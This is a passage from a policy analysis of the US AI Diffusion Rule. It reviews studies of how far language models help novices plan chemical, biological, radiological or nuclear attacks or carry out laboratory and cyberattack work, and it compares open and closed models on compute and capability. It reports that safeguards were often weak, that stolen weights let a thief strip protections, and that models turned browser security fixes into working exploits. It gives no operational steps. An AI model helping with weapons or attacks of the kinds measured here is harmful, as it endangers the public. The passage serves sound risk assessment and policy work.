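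Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* concludes that this was a reasonable precaution, even though developers' tests did not provide strong evidence that amateurs could build biological weapons with AI. The tests mostly left out physical obstacles, so they could show that the danger was plausible but not how large it was.

A much larger planning study, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), found less uplift. The researchers, many of whom worked at Amazon, recruited 527 non-experts to plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. One group used a then-unreleased model from the start, another used only the internet, and a third planned with the internet on the first day and revised their plans with the model on the second. Experts graded the plans without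 knowing who had used the model.

The researchers counted uplift as "material" only if a score rose by at least a tenth of its possible range and the increase was statistically significant. This had to be true both when people wrote a plan with the model and when they used it to revise one.

| Type of weapon | Model-assisted plans with instruction rated expert-level | Experts' estimate of successful delivery | Material uplift |
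|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | 11% | No |
| Biological | 19% | 7% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | 23% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | 8% | No |

The chemical results show why capability and uplift need separate tests. Experts rated the instruction in more than two-thirds of the plans as expert-level, but the model did not improve the plans enough to meet the researchers' standard for uplift. The radiological result is a warning, although the effects of radiological weapons are more local than those of a contagious virus.

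The standard for "material uplift" was strict, so the model could make some difference without meeting it. In the chemical case, it improved the practical side of plans that people had already written. But nobody in the study revised a plan on the second day without the model, so some of the improvement may have come from having another day to work. That possibility makes the lack of material uplift for biological weapons more convincing.

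It is difficult to say why Anthropic's trial and this one disagree about biology. They used different models, participants and grading systems, and Anthropic gave people more time. The Amazon researchers had a much larger sample, but their employer had a commercial interest in finding its model safe. Anthropic's result is hard to dismiss as self-serving because it created extra work and restrictions for the company. Together, the trials suggest that some models in 2025 and 2026 could considerably improve an amateur's plan, but not every capable model could.

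### Working at a computer and in a laboratory

Planning is only part of an attack. Suppose one amateur in five can write a workable plan, and one in twenty of those can carry it out, so one in a hundred succeeds. If a model makes workable plans 2.5 times as common but doesn't help anyone carry them out, 2.5 in a hundred succeed. Better planning therefore raises the danger even though laboratory work remains the larger obstacle. But if almost nobody can do the laboratory work, more workable plans make little difference.

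Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of difficult biology tasks that can be done at a computer, some of which took up to 13 hours. Novices with access to language models were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Expert scores were available for four of the task sets, and novices with models beat the experts on three.

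This is strong evidence of uplift for certain kinds of work, but the sample was small. Ten people without scientific backgrounds did the written tasks, and 47 people with scientific backgrounds and programming experience did the longer computing tasks. Some had experience testing language models or writing prompts. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so people with more skill at using the models might have gained more.

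The largest laboratory experiment found much less. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous answers. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attempted tasks that together resembled producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in.

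Four of the 77 people with language models completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without them. The difference could easily be due to chance. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, and those with language models became less confident over time that the models were helping.

The models did seem to help people make partial progress. In the cell-growing task, 69 percent of people with a model succeeded, compared with 55 percent of those without one, a difference just short of statistical significance. People with models also got further through nearly every stage the researchers tracked. The researchers later combined results from all the tasks and estimated that a model made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean a model made success less likely, to 2.62.

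So few people finished that the trial could have missed a substantial effect. If models had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, raising the completion rate from about 6.6 percent to about 12.3 percent, the trial would have had only a 36 percent chance of detecting it. The trial gives good reason to doubt that models in mid-2025 made laboratory work many times easier for beginners, but it does not rule out a smaller effect that would matter.

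Before the trial, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 12 percent of participants would finish without a model and 27 percent with one. They misjudged both how hard the work was and how much the models would help, which is a reason to give less weight to the expert agreement behind BIS's forecast.

### How far the laboratory results reach

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey argue that the need for hands-on laboratory skill is less of a barrier than developers assume in their safety assessments. They cite a Norwegian extremist who taught himself to carry out complex chemistry and made a bomb.

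Hong's trial offers some support for both sides of this dispute. More than half of the people without a model grew cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard without a teacher. In a 2024 pilot by Anthropic, all eight participants did surprisingly well on basic laboratory tasks, whether or not they had Claude. But very few people in Hong's trial finished the core tasks, even though the researchers gave them a fully equipped laboratory and the necessary materials, both of which a real attacker would have to find.

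Complete beginners may also be the wrong people to study. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some university training in biology may benefit more from models, because they can ask better questions and judge the answers. Hong and colleagues found no clear sign that earlier biology experience changed a model's effect on participants' success at growing cells, but they had excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory work, so their study provides little evidence about how much a model would help a graduate student.

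The models have also changed since the summer of 2025. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a more recent planning trial that compared how well the company's new model and Moonshot's Kimi K3 helped a novice. Reflection acknowledges that the trial was too small to produce a statistically significant result and included no laboratory work. The trial also measures only the marginal risk of publishing another model, not how much either model helps a novice who already has the internet. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

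On the evidence so far, BIS was right that capability would rise and partly right that it would help amateurs. Models help most clearly with planning and analysis, and least with the physical work of making a biological weapon. This help is a meaningful change, but the trials do not establish that models have lowered barriers as significantly and generally as BIS predicted.

### Were these the models BIS had in mind?

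BIS's forecast was about models trained with 10^26 operations, and the trials are a poor test of it because developers rarely disclose their training compute.

Anthropic has not published the training compute of Claude Opus 4, the model that led it to add safeguards. Its December 2026 disclosure that most of that year's Claude models were below the threshold does not cover Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model. Google and OpenAI have not published figures for Gemini 2.5 Pro or o3, which novices used in both the computer tasks and the laboratory trial. Gupta and colleagues do not name the model they tested. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, which became available for the last two weeks of the laboratory trial, was probably below the threshold.

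BIS chose its threshold well if Claude Opus 4 was trained with more than 10^26 operations, because the control would have covered the first model that Anthropic thought needed these safeguards. If the model was below the threshold, Anthropic could have exported its weights without a license despite the danger. In that case, the forecast could have been right about the next generation of models and still have been a bad reason for the threshold.

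### Cyberattacks

There is more real-world evidence about cyberattacks. On November 24, 2026, the National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cybersecurity agency, reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), the agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel. It thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

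BIS predicted that AI would lower barriers to misuse, and AI can do that by making attacks cheaper, even if it gives attackers no new ability. Suppose a criminal spends $500 worth of skilled work on each target, and one attempt in 200 succeeds. Each success costs $100,000, so only large companies are worth attacking. If AI reduces the work to $20 per target, each success costs $4,000, and the same method becomes profitable against many more victims, including a small company that would pay a $10,000 ransom.

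The British statement therefore supports BIS's forecast better than the biology trials do. It is weaker evidence of catastrophe, because a rise in attacks that ordinary precautions can stop, though serious, is different from an amateur shutting down a power grid.

Observed attacks also have no control group. Criminals were already improving their methods before they had capable AI agents. In early 2024, the U.S. Intelligence Community reported that specialization among ransomware gangs was lowering the skill newcomers needed. Some of the later rise might have happened without AI, but it was so fast that AI probably caused much of it.

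According to the agency, attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to closed models. The Diffusion Rule restricted neither route, so enforcing it would have done little to prevent these attacks. Attackers may have used stolen weights in other, undiscovered attacks, but they evidently did not need them to cause the marked rise in attacks.

### Would guarding the weights have reduced the harm?

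Guarding a model's weights should reduce harm mainly because a thief can remove the model's safeguards. Anthropic's planning trial and Hong's laboratory trial both used models without their normal protections, so they give some idea of what a thief would gain over someone with only the internet, but not over an ordinary customer.

As in NTIA's test of marginal risk, the benefit of keeping a model's weights secret depends on the attackers' best alternative. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 amateurs succeed at some harmful task using the internet, and 30 succeed using a model without safeguards. If weak safeguards on the public version let 28 succeed, keeping the weights secret prevents only 2 successes. If better safeguards let only 12 succeed, it prevents 18.

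Some models' safeguards were evidently weak in mid-2025. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6 percent of participants reported little difficulty in getting information with potential for misuse, despite the safeguards. Not all of this information would have been dangerous, but for many purposes a stolen copy of a model might have given these participants little more than the normal version did.

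Safeguards can improve, however. Gupta and colleagues report that after finding uplift for radiological weapons, the developer trained the model to resist such requests and updated a separate content filter. In a repeat test, the model no longer reached the researchers' threshold for concern. But a thief who steals the weights can escape these safeguards, and gains more by doing so as they improve.

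Anthropic seems to have accepted this reasoning. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes new precautions against both misuse of Claude Opus 4 and theft of its weights. They applied wherever Anthropic kept the weights, including in the United States, and did not depend on the number of training operations. But TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* reports that the company still considered itself vulnerable to attack by a nation-state. The precautions were therefore more likely to keep the model from a terrorist group than from a foreign intelligence service.

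## Have open-weight models stayed behind closed ones?

The exemption for open models and the Note 2 exclusion both depended on how far the best open models were behind the best closed ones, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not say how large that gap was when it published the rule in January 2025. Five days later, a Chinese company released an open model that came close to the best models American companies were selling.

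### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek made R1 by applying extensive reinforcement learning to V3, an efficient model it had published a few weeks earlier. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) explains that R1 is cheaper to run because it uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights at a time. A newsletter from January 31, 2025, listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, described R1 as a rival to OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. OpenAI had released a preview of o1 in September 2024, so DeepSeek was about four months behind.

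Epoch AI estimates that the May 2025 version of R1 took 4.0 × 10^24 operations to train, 4% of the threshold. It scored 142.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a closed model three months older, scored 142.0 and took about eight times as much compute to train.

BIS had said that closed developers were ahead partly because they had private techniques. DeepSeek weakened that part of the explanation by publishing an account of how it trained R1, which allowed other developers to copy the approach.

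Even so, BIS was probably right that the best closed models were stronger. OpenAI's next reasoning model, o3, announced in December 2024, scored about five points more than the May version of R1. Benchmarks may also have made R1 look better than it was in practice. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) goes as far as to say that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work.

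### Measuring the gap in months

Researchers usually express the gap as a length of time. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) takes an open model's score on the day of its release, finds the first closed model that scored at least as high, and counts the time between the two releases. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, released its open model GLM-5.2 in June 2026. On an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, it matched GPT-5.4, which OpenAI had released 3.4 months earlier.

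An open model's lag behind closed models is smallest on the day it is released. If it is four months behind at release and nobody publishes a better open model for another five months, the lag will have grown to nine months by then.

The result also depends heavily on the tests. On the ECI scores that Epoch AI published in August 2026, GLM-5.2 had 152.7 points. The first closed model to score higher was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, which makes the gap seven months instead of 3.4. Neither figure is precise. Epoch's plausible range for GLM-5.2, 149.0 to 159.7, includes the scores of both GPT-5, from August 2025, and GPT-5.5, from April 2026.

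Open models may do unusually well on public tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers cannot see, and concludes that the public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. It also notes that private tests could overstate the gap. People who run them on Chinese open models may use outside hosting companies, and a badly configured copy would make a model look weaker than it is.

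### The gap from 2025 to late 2026

Two government bodies have measured the gap themselves. One is the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. CAISI succeeded the US AI Safety Institute, whose technical opinions exporters could have relied on under Note 2, so its results are probably the closest to what BIS would have used. In May 2026, it found the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026). In July, according to Tabbit (2026), it judged GLM-5.2 comparable to GPT-5.2, a closed model from December 2025.

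The other is Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which studied hacking ability. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that the institute gave models 70 tests of narrow skills, on which GLM-5.2's results were closest to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released 4.3 months earlier. On longer exercises, where a model must attack a simulated network by itself, its results were closer to those of Claude Opus 4.5, which was about seven months old.

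Z.ai released a stronger model, GLM-5.3, in August. CAISI's combined tests put it about four months behind the American frontier, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026).

| Published | Measured by | Open models | Abilities tested | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | The best available | General | 3 months, or 7 ECI points |
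| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | The best since January 2026 | General | 4 months, or 8 ECI points |
| June 2026 | yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2 | General | 3.4 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI, as reported by Tabbit | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Models from January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
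| By October 2026 | CAISI, as reported by EconoTimes | GLM-5.3 | Combined tests | About 4 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

All of these estimates put open models three to ten months behind closed ones. It is harder to tell whether the gap is closing. Epoch's average for general ability changed little between October 2025 and May 2026. AISI's figures for hacking show the gap clearly narrowing, but Epoch's later estimate of six to seven months is at the upper end of AISI's 2026 range.

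The apparent rapid progress in CAISI's three results, from eight months behind to four, partly reflects which models it tested. DeepSeek V4 Pro was not the best open model when it came out. Four days earlier, Moonshot had released Kimi K2.6, which Epoch scores slightly higher.

### The leading open models of 2026

Moonshot's Kimi K3 was the strongest open model on general tests in the summer of 2026. Moonshot offered it as a service from July 16 and published the weights on July 27 (Willison 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). It scored 57.1 on the Artificial Analysis index, against 59.9 for Claude Fable 5 and 51.1 for GLM-5.2, the next-best open model (codepointer, *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*). It also came first in a public coding contest where people compare models' work without knowing which model produced it.

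*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 was significantly worse at hacking than the newest frontier models. But Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes a set of long attack exercises on which every publicly evaluated model scored zero at the end of 2025. Closed models began to solve some of them in early 2026, and Kimi K3 did so a few months later.

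GLM-5.3 shows how uneven the gap can be within one subject. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* gives its results beside those of the closed model Claude Mythos 5:

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding flaws in software) | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench (building attacks that use a flaw) | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym (attack tasks completed in six hours) | 130 | 247 |

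The open-weight model GLM-5.3 matched a newer closed model at finding flaws but was well behind it at turning them into working attacks. It was closer to Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier closed model. In Anthropic's ExploitBench runs, GLM-5.3 completed a full attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56.

Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks after offering the model as a service, then published them. DeepSeek published the full weights of V4 Pro under a license that lets anyone copy and change them, and Alibaba published a version of Qwen3.8-Max. However, some Chinese developers keep their models closed. *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026) lists ERNIE 5.0 as one of these closed models.

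### Has any open model passed 10^26 operations?

BIS began its case for the exemption by saying it knew of no open model above the threshold. Going by published estimates, there was still none in late 2026. The figures below come from Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 training operations and from its capability data.

| Open model | Weights published | Estimated training operations | Share of the threshold |
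|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 38% |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated version | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 4% |
| Grok 2 | August 2025 | 3.0 × 10^25 | 30% |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 9.7 × 10^24 | 10% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro is far more capable than Llama 3.1 405B but took about a quarter of the compute to train. Open developers have caught up mainly through better methods rather than larger training runs, so BIS would have had little warning of their progress from counting training operations.

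Kimi K3 is the open-weight model most likely to have reached 10^26 training operations. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* reports that the model has 2.8 trillion weights and uses 104 billion of them for each token. Training therefore takes about 6 × 104 billion, or 6.2 × 10^11, operations per token, and Moonshot would have needed about 160 trillion tokens to reach 10^26. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) reports 15.5 trillion training tokens for the previous generation. A tenfold increase in one year is unlikely, although reinforcement learning would add operations that this calculation leaves out.

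Elon Musk's company xAI could change the answer by publishing Grok 3, which would be the first open model above the threshold. Epoch estimates that training it took 4.6 × 10^26 operations. The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model* reports that when xAI published Grok 2 in August 2025, Musk said Grok 3 would follow in about six months. He repeated the promise in February 2026, but *Community questions Elon Musk's missed timeline for open-sourcing Grok 3* reports that xAI had still not kept it a year after he first made it. Grok 3 dates from early 2025, and several smaller open models have already surpassed it.

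### Applying Note 2 to late 2026

To apply Note 2 in late 2026, an exporter would have needed to identify the best open model and estimate how many operations it would take to match that model using the most efficient published methods. Only an estimate above 10^26 would have exempted any closed models from the controls.

On general tests, the model to match is Kimi K3. Moonshot has not disclosed how many tokens it used, so this example borrows a figure from DeepSeek. Epoch's estimate for V4 Pro, which uses 49 billion weights per token, implies about 33 trillion tokens. With the same amount of data, Kimi K3 would have taken:

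6 × 104 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 2.1 × 10^25 operations

Moonshot published a 47-page report on its methods and released much of the code, so an efficient developer following those methods should need no more compute than Moonshot did. The Note 2 figure would then be about 2.1 × 10^25 operations, well below the 10^26 threshold, so the exclusion would not exempt any additional models.

A less efficient developer would need much more. Epoch's ECI data give a rough idea of the range:

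- DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 149.7 with 9.7 × 10^24 operations.
- GPT-5 scored 150.0 with about 6.6 × 10^25, or 6.8 times as many.
- Grok 4 scored 147.1 with about 5.0 × 10^26, or 52 times as many.

Epoch calls the last two compute estimates speculative. The two closed models are also more than eight months older than V4 Pro, so their developers had older methods to work with. If matching Kimi K3 took 6.8 times the efficient figure, as GPT-5's ratio suggests, the Note 2 figure would be 1.4 × 10^26. With Grok 4's ratio it would be about 1.1 × 10^27. Four American closed models would then have fared as follows:

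| Closed model | Estimated operations | Efficient methods (threshold 10^26) | GPT-5's ratio (threshold 1.4 × 10^26) | Grok 4's ratio (threshold 1.1 × 10^27) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10^25 | Free | Free | Free |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | License needed | License needed | Free |
| Grok 3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | License needed | License needed | Free |
| Grok 4 | 5.0 × 10^26 | License needed | License needed | Free |

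The entry for Claude Opus 4 is especially uncertain, since Epoch thinks its training probably took between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 operations. At the lower end, its weights would not have been controlled in any column.

The regulation specified the most efficient published methods, so the efficient column would have applied. No earlier open model would have raised the threshold either. Even Llama 3.1 405B took less than half of 10^26 operations to train, and its developer's methods were not the most efficient. On these estimates, Note 2 would have had no effect on any closed model between January 2025 and late 2026.

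### Operations or power

This result conflicts with BIS's promise in the preamble to exempt any closed model "less powerful" than the best open one. By that test, Grok 4 should have been exempt by the spring of 2026, because DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6 both had higher scores. Under the regulation, xAI would still have needed a license to sell Grok 4's weights to a cloud provider in Warsaw, even though the provider could have downloaded either of the higher-scoring Chinese models for free.

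Counting operations and measuring power can also give different answers when a better open model comes out. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that Z.ai attributes every improvement to further training done after the base model. If the rule measured power, the release would have strengthened the case for freeing closed models that were good at hacking. But the Note 2 figure counts operations, and it might have changed very little, depending on how much further training Z.ai did.

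To measure a model's power, BIS would have had to decide which abilities counted. Kimi K3 was the best open model on general tests, while CAISI found GLM-5.3 the best at hacking among those it evaluated. The regulation called for a combination of widely used benchmarks but did not say how much each should count. If general tests counted most, the regulation could have freed a closed model from control even if it was far better than any open one at building cyberattacks.

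### Is a lead of several months enough?

The gap between closed and open models limits how long guarding weights can help. Suppose a developer releases a closed model in January, and an equally capable open model appears in June. Security measures that stop a theft in March keep the model's abilities from the thief for three months, until the thief can download the open model.

By the time Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, it had listed 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects. Even a lag of a few months could have given programmers with a similar closed model a head start on flaws like these. Open models were furthest behind at building attacks in the tests, which suggests that defenders also had extra time between learning of a flaw and facing cheap automated attacks on it.

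That time helps only if fixes reach users quickly. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public, but users had not yet received them in an update. An attacker with a capable open model can learn about a flaw from its fix.

The argument that the gap is too short is strongest against licensing. If BIS took six months to approve a foreign host, an open model as good as the one in the application might already be available. A lead of four to eight months gives little protection against biological weapons under any procedure.

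The lead could also grow. In its report on Kimi K3, Moonshot said it built a much larger model partly because most open developers had stopped making their models larger and were relying on better post-training, so the strongest closed models would keep pulling away (summarized in genaiassembling, *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*). Other Chinese developers may find it hard to follow Moonshot if they lose access to American chips or can no longer distill American models. The gap also depends on whether a few companies keep publishing their best work.

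On balance, the measurements support protecting closed weights for several months after a model's release, at least against hackers. They give less support to requiring case-by-case licenses, because a license might take as long to obtain as a closed model's lead over open ones lasts. Security conditions like those in BIS's license exception suit a short lead better, because a company can meet them before the model exists and protect the weights from the day training ends.
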